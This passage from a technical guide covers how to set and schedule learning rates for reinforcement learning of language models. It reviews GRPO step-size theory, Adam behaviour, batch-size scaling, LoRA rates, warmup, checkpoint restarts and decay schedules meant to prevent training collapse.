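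The reward may still rise at a learning rate above the limit, because $L$ is the worst curvature anywhere and the surface may be flatter along the actual step. But by the formula, a rate that is too high can do more harm than one that is too low. The guaranteed gain is largest at half the limit. A third of that rate still guarantees 56% of the gain, while three times that rate could lower the reward by up to three times the gain.

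Lowering the learning rate can't fix a gradient estimate that points the wrong way on average. If the estimate has a bias $b$, the term linear in $\eta$ becomes $\eta(S+\nabla J\cdot b)$. When the bias opposes the true gradient strongly enough, this term is negative, and a lower learning rate only makes the reward fall more slowly. Training–inference mismatch can cause such a bias.

The values 0.2 and 0.022 are for plain gradient steps and mean nothing as Adam settings. Adam moves the weights by $\eta u$, where $u$ is the first moment divided by the square root of the second. The same argument gives a limit of

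$$\eta<\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla J\cdot u]}{L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

As the true gradient shrinks, the numerator of Adam's update (the average gradient) shrinks with it, but noise keeps the denominator (the root-mean-square gradient) from shrinking. Even if a weight's gradients are pure noise, Adam with $\beta_1=0.9$ moves it by about 0.23 times the learning rate per step. A learning rate can also become unsafe for Adam while remaining safe for plain gradient descent. If the signal and the noise both become ten times smaller, plain gradient descent takes steps ten times smaller, and its largest safe learning rate stays the same. Adam's steps don't shrink, so its largest safe learning rate falls tenfold.

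### The Gradient Gap and its threshold

Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, derive a limit specifically for pass-or-fail rewards. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.) They start with a single prompt, to which the model gives a correct response with probability $J$. Let $g^+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses, and $g^-$ the average over wrong ones. The Gradient Gap is $g^+-g^-$, and it is proportional to the policy gradient:

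$$\nabla J=J(1-J)\,(g^+-g^-)$$

The factor $J(1-J)$ makes the policy gradient small when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The gap omits that factor, leaving only the direction and strength of the difference between good and bad responses.

Now let an update move the weights by a distance $s$ in a direction $w$ of length 1. The alignment $\Delta\mu=w\cdot(g^+-g^-)$ measures how well this direction agrees with the gap. Suk and Duan track the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{J}{1-J}$, and prove that

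$$\text{change in log-odds}\ \ge\ \Delta\mu\,s-C s^2$$

The constant $C$ depends on how large the gradient of a response's log-probability can be and how fast it can change. As in the one-step bound, the gain is linear in the step size $s$ and the penalty is quadratic. If $s$ is at most $\Delta\mu/(2C)$ (and below a second limit that guards against very large steps), the log-odds rise by at least $\Delta\mu\,s/2$ per step. For example, with $\Delta\mu=1$ and $C=10$, the largest such step is 0.05, which raises the log-odds by at least 0.025. Going from 50% to 90% correct requires a rise of 2.2, which takes at most 88 steps of this size if the alignment holds.

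Suk and Duan also show that steps that are too large can make training fail. They construct a problem in which every update has positive alignment, yet the success rate falls after each update and approaches zero. They call the threshold sharp because the guarantee and this failure result depend on alignment and response length in the same way. But the constants differ so much that failure in the constructed problem begins at a step size roughly 240 times larger than the guarantee allows. The theory doesn't establish what happens in between, or that every problem fails above the threshold.

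#### Response length and success rate

The largest safe step is inversely proportional to response length, so doubling the length halves it. GRPO divides by response length, which shrinks its steps by the right amount. Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation of the rewards, does not shrink its steps this way.

The safe step also shrinks as the success rate rises, in proportion to $1-J$. GRPO's own step shrinks only as $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, and Dr. GRPO's as $J(1-J)$. Setting each to 1 at a success rate of 50% gives:

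| Success rate | Safe step | GRPO's step | Dr. GRPO's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At a success rate of 99%, GRPO's step is ten times larger relative to the safe step than at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why accuracy under a fixed learning rate often stalls below 100%. However, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* finds that dividing by the standard deviation made training on GSM8K more stable, especially on harder problems whose rewards varied a lot. Success rates on those problems are far from 99%, so the two findings are compatible.

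#### How far the theory applies

The proofs assume bounds on the log-probability gradients that are unknown for real language models, so the threshold can't be calculated and used as a learning rate setting. They also require the step size to adapt to the alignment and to be zero whenever the alignment is negative. The comparison with GRPO leaves out ratio clipping and repeated updates on one batch. Most of the analysis treats one prompt at a time, although an extension covers the average success rate over many prompts. In a mixed batch, one update may suit some prompts and overshoot on others.

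The table above also assumes plain gradient steps. If all responses become twice as long, dividing by length halves the whole gradient, but Adam largely cancels a change that scales every gradient equally. Under Adam, dividing by length therefore mostly changes the relative weight of shorter and longer responses.

The simulations use bandits, simple problems in which the learner picks one action and immediately receives a reward. One has 100 actions and a varying context that determines which action is right. At a fixed step size of 0.1, the learner quickly reached a high success rate in some contexts, but in others it overshot, and its success rate fell towards zero and never recovered. Success followed the predicted S-shaped curve when plotted against the accumulated alignment.

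The language-model runs are weaker evidence. Suk and Duan trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, using only 16 responses per step. They used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ on GSM8K and $10^{-6}$ on two harder datasets. Accuracy again rose with the accumulated gap, but a sum of positive terms always grows, so any run that improves will show a similar relationship. They used only one learning rate per dataset, so they did not test whether crossing the threshold causes a collapse.

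### Rescaling the rewards does not help

Adam cancels a constant factor in the gradients, so scaling down the rewards does not make the updates smaller. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this makes a family of GRPO-like methods insensitive to the scale of the rewards. For example, changing the possible rewards from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 50 and 100 leaves the updates the same, but using 0, 49 and 100 changes them because the middle reward is then worth slightly less relative to the others.

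Standard GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the reward scale before the optimizer step. Variants such as Dr. GRPO skip this division, but Adam then cancels the scale. Either way, someone who wants smaller steps has to lower the learning rate.

Fontana and colleagues name two exceptions. The first is training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Smaller rewards make that penalty relatively stronger, which changes what the model learns. The second is an epsilon too large to ignore. Some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$ instead of the default $10^{-8}$, and papers often don't report the value.

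The proof also assumes that the scale stays constant throughout the run. If an engineer using Dr. GRPO divides the rewards by ten partway through, Adam's second-moment estimate still includes the older, larger gradients. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the updates first shrink to about a tenth of their usual size, then recover slowly, to 16% after 1,000 steps and 41% after 3,000. The run may well become more stable, but only because the effective learning rate is temporarily lower.

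### Adjusting the rate to the batch size

A larger batch averages out more noise, so it allows a higher learning rate. In the earlier example with $S=0.1$, four times as many independent responses would cut $V$ from 9 to 2.25 and raise the plain limit from 0.022 to 0.085.

When noise dominates, the plain limit is roughly $2S/(LV)$, so doubling the batch doubles it. Adam provides part of this increase automatically. It divides by the square root of the second moment, which consists mostly of noise and shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$ when the batch doubles. The learning rate has to supply the other factor of $\sqrt2$, which leads to a square-root rule:

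$$\eta(B)=\eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0}$$

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B with math problems and eight responses per prompt. The baseline was a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 128 prompts per batch. For batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts, the accuracy curves nearly coincided when plotted against the number of responses used. The gradient norm also fell almost in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size, as expected if noise dominates. At 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, the accuracy curves departed from the others and the gradient norm no longer fell as fast.

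With the learning rate kept at $10^{-6}$, doubling the batch size increased the number of responses the model needed to reach the same accuracy by 67%. For a given total number of responses, it made little difference whether they came from many prompts with small groups or fewer prompts with larger groups.

These experiments provide little evidence about late collapse. They compare gradient norms over the first 160,000 responses, which is 156 updates with batches of 128 prompts and only about 20 with batches of 1,024. The rule is a good starting point for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes, but the new run may still fail later.

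### Rates in published runs

A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is a common default for training all of a model's weights, but reported rates and results vary widely. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses graded rewards from a verifier model, chose $5\times10^{-6}$ after a sweep because it best balanced stability and performance. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check mathematical proofs, used a tenth of that rate and still saw occasional collapses, in which accuracy dropped suddenly and response length changed sharply. Just before a collapse, the reasoning often became visibly odd, though the final verdict could still be correct.

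| Run | Batch | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, 1B model | 256 responses | 3 × 10⁻⁵, the highest of three | Accuracy fell after step 30 |
| *Beyond Precision*, 4B model | 1,024 responses | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Collapse around step 300 |
| Liu and colleagues, 14B model | 256 or 1,024 responses | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | All four runs collapsed |
| Li and colleagues, 30B model | 1,024 responses | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | On the common curve |
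| Li and colleagues, 30B model | 32,768 responses | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, the highest of seven | Departed from the common curve |
| *Soft-SVeRL* | 256, in groups of 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Chosen for 500-step runs |
| *ProofVerifier*, several sizes | 480, with 8 responses per prompt | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Occasional collapse |

The table doesn't show that any learning rate is safe in every setting. At $10^{-6}$ and 1,024 responses, one model collapsed around step 300 while another looked healthy, but the healthy model's comparison covered only about half as many updates. The runs also differ in their rewards, response lengths and objectives, so the table can't isolate the effect of model size. *INTELLECT-2*, where larger models were less stable, used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$.

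Default settings can also suit a model poorly without causing a collapse. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the recommended settings of VeRL, a widely used training library, with settings found by an automated search. The recommended learning rate was a constant $10^{-6}$. On GSM8K, the search raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 67.3% to 87.1%, but that of Qwen3-14B only from 93.0% to 94.8%. The search changed up to six settings together, including both kinds of clipping, so these gains can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

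### Rates for LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it. The rank is the length of the thin matrices' shorter side, and it determines how many weights are trained. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

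Thinking Machines' *lora primer* recommends a learning rate about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, so a rate of $10^{-6}$ becomes $10^{-5}$. It warns that people often forget to raise the rate when they switch to LoRA.

The factor of ten depends on how the two matrices are initialized and scaled. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports sweeps in several areas, including reinforcement learning. When $A$ starts with random values and the product $BA$ has a constant multiplier of 1, the best rate falls as the square root of the rank, so going from rank 16 to rank 64 halves it. Dividing the product by the rank instead makes the best rate roughly independent of rank, as Thinking Machines found. In another common setup, the paper reports that the best LoRA rate equals the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a tenfold increase would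 make it ten times too high. A LoRA rate copied from another project is therefore only meaningful together with that project's initialization and multiplier.

Short trials may also overestimate the best LoRA learning rate for a long run. $B$ usually starts at zero, and as it grows, changes to $A$ have more effect on the model's output, so the effective learning rate rises during training even if the setting stays constant. The Thinking Machines report, as quoted on the annotation site Hypothesis, gives the best multiplier as about 15 for short runs, falling to 10 for longer ones. This evidence is preliminary and comes from supervised fine-tuning, but it suggests that a sweep of 100 steps would pick a LoRA rate about 50% too high for a long run.

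### Running a sweep

A sweep should use the batch size, group size, response-length limit, number formats and optimizer settings of the planned run, because each can change the learning-rate limit. For full fine-tuning with about 1,000 responses per update, $10^{-6}$ is a reasonable centre for the sweep. The square-root rule adjusts this value for other batch sizes, and LoRA needs the multiplier that fits its setup.

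For a first sweep, it is enough to space the learning rates by about a factor of three, for example $3\times10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$. The highest rate should be one that fails. If every trial succeeds, the sweep doesn't show how close the chosen rate is to the point of failure. At the low end, accuracy that is still climbing after the other runs have levelled off suggests that the rate is too low. Entropy that stays high can be an earlier sign. In the one-billion-parameter sweep, entropy was still 0.516 at the lowest rate, compared with 0.143 at the best one.

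Trials of 80 to 100 steps are enough to rule out the worst learning rates. Chen and colleagues save more time by stopping a trial when, for several steps in a row, the reward drops sharply or stays at zero, or the distance from the reference model grows too fast. They also search on a smaller model from the same family. Combined with the other time savings, this makes each trial up to 14.9 times faster. Trials on a smaller model can help rank the rates, but they can't show that a rate is safe for a larger model, which may be less stable.

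The best two or three rates then need much longer trials. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a small adapter, a constant learning rate and a batch size of 64. The reward peaked near step 200 and was almost zero by step 280. The vLLM run of Qwen3-30B-A3B described earlier improved until about step 280, and the 4-billion-parameter run in *Beyond Precision* improved until about step 300. All three would have looked healthy in a 100-step trial. For similar setups, 500 steps is a sensible minimum, and the trial should continue well past the point where responses become much longer or the reward levels off. A trial shorter than the planned run can't rule out a collapse later in that run.

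Lower learning rates need longer trials because the weights take more steps to move the same distance. If all the updates pointed in the same direction, a run at $3\times10^{-7}$ would need 1,000 steps to move the weights as far as a run at $10^{-6}$ does in 300. If the update directions were unrelated, it would need over 3,000. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at $10^{-7}$ around step 1,500, but its weights may have moved only half as far by then as the faster run's had when it collapsed, or less.

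The trial's learning-rate schedule should also match the planned run's. A schedule that lowers the rate to almost nothing by the end of an 80-step trial may prevent the failure the trial was meant to detect.

Each learning rate on the shortlist should be run with at least two random seeds, especially if correct responses are rare. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also trained its model with a bare prompt that gave only about 0.6 correct responses per batch of 256 at the start. At the same learning rate, one seed reached an accuracy of 0.089 and the other 0.013. If two rates had been run only once each, a difference of that size between them could have come from the seed alone.

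When two rates end with similar accuracy, the lower one is the better choice because, under the one-step bound, a rate that is too high does more harm than one that is too low. A rate about a third of the lowest one that failed leaves some room for the limit to fall later in training. If that rate is too slow at the start or fails near the end, there may be no constant rate that suits the whole run.

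## Warmup, decay and restarts

Most training software lets the learning rate change during a run. Warmup raises it from near zero over the first updates, while Adam has seen very few gradients. Decay lowers it later, when the largest safe rate may have fallen. Restarting from a saved checkpoint mid-run can bring back the problem that warmup solves.

### The first updates

With bias correction, Adam's first update changes a weight by

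$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

With the default epsilon of $10^{-8}$, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves the weight by 0.99 times the learning rate, and a gradient ten thousand times larger moves it by almost exactly the learning rate. Only gradients near or below epsilon give noticeably smaller steps, so for larger gradients the update depends almost entirely on the gradient's sign.

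That sign comes from a single batch. Suppose a weight's true gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. The first batch then gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Every such weight still moves by the full learning rate, so about 46% of them take a full step in the wrong direction.

Later, the first moment averages over about ten gradients, and much of the noise cancels. A weight whose gradients are pure noise then typically moves by 0.23 times the learning rate, so the first update is more than four times as long as an ordinary one. The penalty in the one-step bound grows with the square of the update's length, so it is 19 times as large for the first update.

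A linear warmup over $T_w$ updates multiplies the learning rate by $t/T_w$ at update $t$. For a pure-noise weight and a warmup of 25 updates, the typical step, as a fraction of the full learning rate, is:

| Update | Without warmup | With warmup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Much later | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The second moment starts at a thousandth of the squared gradient, and bias correction multiplies it by 1,000 to restore it to the right size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives nearly the opposite reason for warmup, mistakenly claiming that this multiplication makes the first steps much smaller than intended.

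Skipping warmup is more likely to harm the start of a run than to cause a collapse 300 steps later. The updates are oversized only for about the first 25 steps, and at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ a few oversized steps don't move the model far.

#### Warmup lengths in practice

*INTELLECT-2* used 25 warmup steps with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-7}$. If these are optimizer steps, the warmup covered just over three batches of rollouts, because each batch was used for eight updates. *Structure Over Scale* used 10% of its run for warmup, or 67 of 674 steps. Both are broadly in line with the guide's typical 3–10% for fine-tuning, although 25 steps would be a smaller share of a long run.

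*INTELLECT-2* lists its warmup setting without comparing alternatives, and *Structure Over Scale* introduced warmup and decay together, so neither tests warmup separately. The evidence from pretraining is better. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), credits warmup with reducing gradient instability early in training, which allows higher peak learning rates. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) ranked warmup lengths for a 100-million-parameter model before and after the learning rate decayed. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and the changes, which occurred at higher peak rates, favoured a longer warmup. These comparisons used a single random seed.

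The learning rates in a 25-step warmup add up to 13 full-rate steps, so the run loses the equivalent of only 12. This loss is small enough that warmup is worth including even without a controlled test in reinforcement learning.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

A checkpoint that contains only the model's weights omits Adam's running averages and step count. When training resumes, Adam restarts from step one, and its first update moves every weight with a gradient well above epsilon by the full learning rate. If the learning rate schedule resumes where it stopped, no warmup reduces the size of this update.

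The result depends on which parts of the optimizer's state survive. The table gives the typical step for a pure-noise weight, in learning rates, with Adam's default constants and gradients of the same size before and after the restart:

| Update after restart | Everything restored | Averages and count reset | Averages reset, count kept | Averages kept, count reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.07 |
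| 10 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The most dangerous mistake is to clear Adam's moment averages but keep its step count, which can happen when custom code zeroes the averages by hand. With a high step count, Adam applies almost no correction for averages that start at zero. The second moment recovers much more slowly than the first, so the steps are still three times too large after 100 updates.

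Restoring the full optimizer state is the safest way to restart training. If that state is unavailable, the optimizer's step count should also start from zero, and the learning rate should warm up again.

Starting a new run from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning may carry a separate risk. *INTELLECT-2* compares two 32-billion-parameter models built on the same pretrained model. QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, became unstable earlier than a DeepSeek model that had not. The paper tentatively attributes this to the earlier training, but the two models also differ in other ways. A new warmup would not remove this fragility, because warmup affects only the first updates.

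#### Adam-Rel

Someone might deliberately choose the method in the last column of the table. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) proposed Adam-Rel, which keeps Adam's averages but resets its step count whenever the training objective changes. In PPO, the objective changes with every new batch of samples.

Their reason is that a new objective may bring much larger gradients, while the second moment still reflects the old ones. In their model, a weight has had a constant gradient for a long time, and the gradient then becomes $k$ times larger and stays there. After $n$ updates at the new size, Adam's step in learning rates is

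$$u_n=\frac{\beta_1^n+k(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n+k^2(1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

For $k=10$, the step is 1.8 at the first update and peaks at 5.2 around the 17th. For a very large $k$, it starts at 3.2 and peaks at about 6.6. Both peaks exceed the maximum of 3.2 given by Kingma and Ba, which applies to a single large gradient after a long series of zeros. Here the large gradients continue, and the first moment adjusts to them long before the second does.

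Resetting the count multiplies the step by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}{1-\beta_1^n}$$

For a very large $k$, this cancels the overshoot exactly and the step stays at 1. If the gradients haven't grown, the factor is 0.32 at the first update, falls to 0.15 by the tenth and then slowly returns to 1. Adam-Rel therefore lowers the learning rate after every reset, even when the gradients haven't grown.

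The experiments used video games and much smaller networks than language models. On ten Atari games with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, Adam-Rel had a human-normalised score of 65.7%, against 28.8% for ordinary Adam and 23.5% for Adam with a full reset. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games, and a full reset at every batch did much worse than either. Discarding the averages once, at a restart, loses far less information than discarding them at every batch.

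But Ellis and colleagues measured much smaller jumps in gradient norm than the ones that motivated Adam-Rel. In the survival game Craftax, the norm rose by about 29% after each new batch under Adam and 45% under Adam-Rel. By their formula, jumps of this size can make a step at most 45% too large. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the temporary cut in step size may explain part of Adam-Rel's benefit.

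They leave reinforcement learning from human feedback to future work. In GRPO with one update per batch, resetting Adam's step count at every batch would multiply every step by 0.32. With eight updates per batch, as in *INTELLECT-2*, the average factor would be 0.20. A fair test on a language model would therefore need to include ordinary Adam at a third or a fifth of the learning rate.

### A run that collapses at one rate and survives at another

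*Beyond Precision* makes the most detailed case for lowering the learning rate during a run. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 math problems. Each update used a new batch of 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, with up to 8,192 tokens per response.

At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, accuracy on the AIME math competitions fell sharply near step 300, as the training–inference mismatch surged. The team's December 2025 post on *Beyond Precision* puts both changes at steps 350 to 400. The smoothed gradient norm also rose. The team had capped this norm at 1 and divided it by response length before smoothing, so longer responses alone don't explain the rise. The team attributes it to noise, but a growing bias in the gradient could also cause it.

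With a constant learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed much lower. Accuracy grew slowly, then surged around step 1,500. The team argues that, given this uneven growth, the run was not just the faster run at a tenth of the speed.

#### Smaller datasets

Ordinary schedules need an end point, and a natural choice is a number of passes through the data. The team tested whether passes predict the collapse by training on parts of the dataset at $10^{-6}$. The numbers of passes below follow from the batch size:

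| Share of the data | Steps per pass | Result | Passes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 204 | Collapse at steps 300–400 | 1.5–2 |
| 25% | 51 | Drop at steps 500–600 | 10–12 |
| 2.5% | 5 | Still improving at step 300 | about 59 |

The number of passes is clearly a poor guide, since it differs at least fivefold between the two collapses. The step count is a better but inexact guide, since it differs by a factor of 1.25 to 2. These runs don't compare the team's schedule with an ordinary one, so a cosine or linear decay over a fixed number of steps might still have prevented the collapse.

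#### Response length as the trigger

The proposed schedule starts the learning rate at $10^{-6}$ and halves it after every fixed period until it reaches $10^{-7}$. The team recommends setting the period to 1.8 times the step at which average response length surges. This surge came around step 100, long before accuracy fell, when the average jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps.

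| Model | Surge | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 204 | Stable, slightly better accuracy |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 250 | Collapse, but later |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 100 | Little loss from the early decay |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 | Best of the three |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 204 | AIME 2024 accuracy declined |

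The factor of 1.8 was fitted to two models, with three periods tried on each. The 204 steps were originally one pass through the data. The 8-billion-parameter runs suggest that the best period follows the surge more closely than it follows the length of a pass, but the rule was not tested on a third model. The post describes a multi-turn run of the 8-billion-parameter model that stayed stable with a period of 50, but it does not give a surge for that run and claims the warning pattern only for single-turn training.

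The theoretical argument starts from the sampling and training programs. If each token's probabilities differ slightly between them, the contexts they produce drift apart as a response gets longer. The team proves that the resulting error in the average gradient is at most

$$\lVert\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\rVert\le 2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2$$

Here $T$ is the response length, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the programs for one token, and $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of a token's gradient. Tripling the response length raises the upper limit on the error ninefold, although the actual error may grow much less.

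This theorem concerns bias, which a lower learning rate can't correct by itself. Lowering the rate makes sense here only if smaller updates also keep the mismatch small. The experiments show a smaller mismatch at lower rates, but the proof doesn't explain why.

Response length also rises in healthy runs. *SortedRL* (2026) found that length and performance generally rose together. Its method groups responses by length before training on them, which produces a repeating pattern of short and long batches. A trigger that lowered the learning rate at every jump in length would do so needlessly in such a run.

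#### Decay with other remedies

The team also tested whether importance-sampling corrections make decay unnecessary. Truncated importance sampling, which capped each token's correction factor at 2, prevented the collapse of the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding decay improved accuracy further and reduced the spikes in the mismatch. With truncation alone, however, performance on another math test dropped clearly late in training. Masked importance sampling, which removed tokens with a factor above 2, only delayed the collapse, but adding decay kept that run stable.

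Another proposed fix is to train in FP16 instead of BF16, the 16-bit number format models usually train in. BF16 has a wide range but coarse steps between numbers, while FP16 has steps eight times finer for numbers of ordinary size. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) claims that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch. In *Beyond Precision*, however, the FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 run, and the same decay schedule stabilised it. One failed run shows that FP16 doesn't guarantee stability, but not that it fails in general.

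### Prevention or postponement

A lower rate might only postpone the collapse. If all updates point the same way, the distance the weights move is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, so the run at $10^{-7}$ needs 3,000 steps to move them as far as 300 steps at $10^{-6}$. The paper describes the $10^{-7}$ run only up to the surge near step 1,500.

The run with decay is a better test. According to the post, decay kept the mismatch low until near step 3,000. If that run used the preferred period of 204, it had passed the collapsed run's distance by step 396 and reached twice that distance by step 3,000.

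The answer changes if the updates point in unrelated directions, as successive gradients nearly did in the measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues. The squared distance then grows with the sum of the squared learning rates, and small rates count for much less. The table converts each run into the number of steps at $10^{-6}$ that would cover the same distance:

| Schedule | Counted to step | Updates in the same direction | Updates in unrelated directions | Result |
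|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 300 | 300 | Collapse |
| Constant 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 | 150 | 15 | Still healthy |
| Halved every 125 steps | 1,000 | 284 | 171 | Stable |
| Halved every 204 steps | 1,000 | 401 | 273 | Stable |
| Halved every 204 steps | 3,000 | 601 | 293 | Mismatch still low |
| Halved every 250 steps | 1,000 | 469 | 332 | Collapse |

For unrelated updates, both stable schedules have counts below 300, the step at which the constant run collapsed, though one comes close at 204. The failed schedule's count is above 300. These results fit a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that the model tolerates a limited amount of random movement and the timing of that movement hardly matters. The runs don't rule this out, but there are too few to establish it, especially since real updates are neither fully aligned nor fully unrelated. Running the schedule with the count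 of 204 for 10,000 steps would help test the explanation, because its count would then reach 363.

Another useful comparison would be a constant rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, which equals the average of the 204-step schedule over its first 1,000 steps. Without it, the benefit of lowering the rate at the right moment can't be separated from the benefit of a lower average rate.

The experiments also cover only two model sizes from one family, and all the tasks are mathematics. The paper doesn't report the number of random seeds or the variation between repeated runs. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as collapse versus 3,000 stable steps, but it could explain the small differences between periods. There is strong evidence that a lower learning rate greatly delays this collapse, but much weaker evidence that the timing rule applies to other runs.

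### Other schedules

*Structure Over Scale* comes closest to an independent replication. Its Qwen3-8B run with a constant learning rate collapsed by step 280, and the paper reports that constant rates failed with every training method it tried. It plots only one of these runs. The replacement was a linear warmup followed by cosine decay, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve:

$$\eta_t=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right)$$

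Here $T$ is the length of the run, and the final rate $\eta_{\min}$ was 15% of the peak. This schedule prevented the failure in the main experiments, but in a run of 674 steps, the rate is still 77% of its peak at step 280. Such a mild reduction may have been enough to prevent the failure, but the warmup could also have prevented it. The plotted collapse occurred on a different dataset from the 674-step runs, so the step numbers are only roughly comparable.

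The same schedule failed with LoRA at rank 128 or above, where accuracy ended below 5%, compared with 73–79% at lower ranks. The paper also cites Thinking Machines' finding that constant rates are stable with large batches. That finding is compatible with the paper's own results, since its updates used only 64 responses, from eight prompts, so their gradients must have been noisy.

Learning-rate decay seems to do little harm to final scores in runs that don't collapse. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a rate that fell linearly from $2\times10^{-6}$ to zero, and with a constant rate of $10^{-6}$, which equals the average of the decaying rate. Final scores for ordinary GRPO were 0.424 with decay and 0.420 without. Unlike *Beyond Precision*, this comparison matches the average rates, but it covers only healthy runs, so it can't show whether the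 timing of decay prevents a collapse.

In pretraining, a popular schedule holds the learning rate constant and lowers it only in the last 10–20% of the run. In a planned run of 1,000 steps, that decay would begin between steps 800 and 900, too late to help if the model collapses at step 300.

For a run like the ones in *Beyond Precision*, a reasonable schedule warms up over about 25 steps and then holds the rate at $10^{-6}$. If response length triples around step 110, multiplying by 1.8 gives a decay period of 198 steps. The rate then halves after steps 198, 396 and 594, reaching $1.25\times10^{-7}$, and stays at $10^{-7}$ from step 792. If the timing is in doubt, decaying early is better, because a period of 125 steps only slightly reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, while a period of 250 ended in collapse. A full checkpoint from just before the surge in length, including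 the optimizer's state, makes it possible to try an earlier decay without starting again.

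## How Adam turns gradients into unstable steps: findings from pretraining

Adam's step size depends on more than the learning rate. Adam also divides each update by the square root of its second moment, a running average of squared gradients that can be much too small for the next gradient. Most research on this problem concerns pretraining, the earlier and longer stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The usual symptom in pretraining is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss.

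The loss spiked dozens of times while Google trained PaLM, a large language model. The developers restarted training from about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. When they later trained on the skipped batches, the loss did not spike. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that the data alone can't have caused the spikes. A spike occurs only when the model trains on a particular batch while the model and optimizer are in a particular state.

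### Gradients smaller than epsilon

To find out what that state is, Molybog and colleagues examined four language models trained at Meta. All four runs used $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.95$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$.

| Parameters | Batch size | Learning rate | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | No explosive spikes |
| 30 billion | 8,192 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | No explosive spikes |
| 65 billion | 8,192 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | Moderate instability |
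| 546 billion | 65,536 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Prominent spikes |

In the largest model, the gradients of the early layers were orders of magnitude smaller than those of the later ones, and four layers had a gradient norm well below Adam's epsilon. Weights with gradients this small barely move. With a constant gradient of $10^{-10}$ and an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, Adam multiplies the learning rate by $10^{-10}/(10^{-10}+10^{-8})$, so each step is about 1% of the learning rate.

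These weights barely change and a huge batch averages out most of the noise, so their gradients are nearly the same at every step. Their steps stay small only because of epsilon, without which the first moment divided by the square root of the second would be close to +1 or −1 for each weight.

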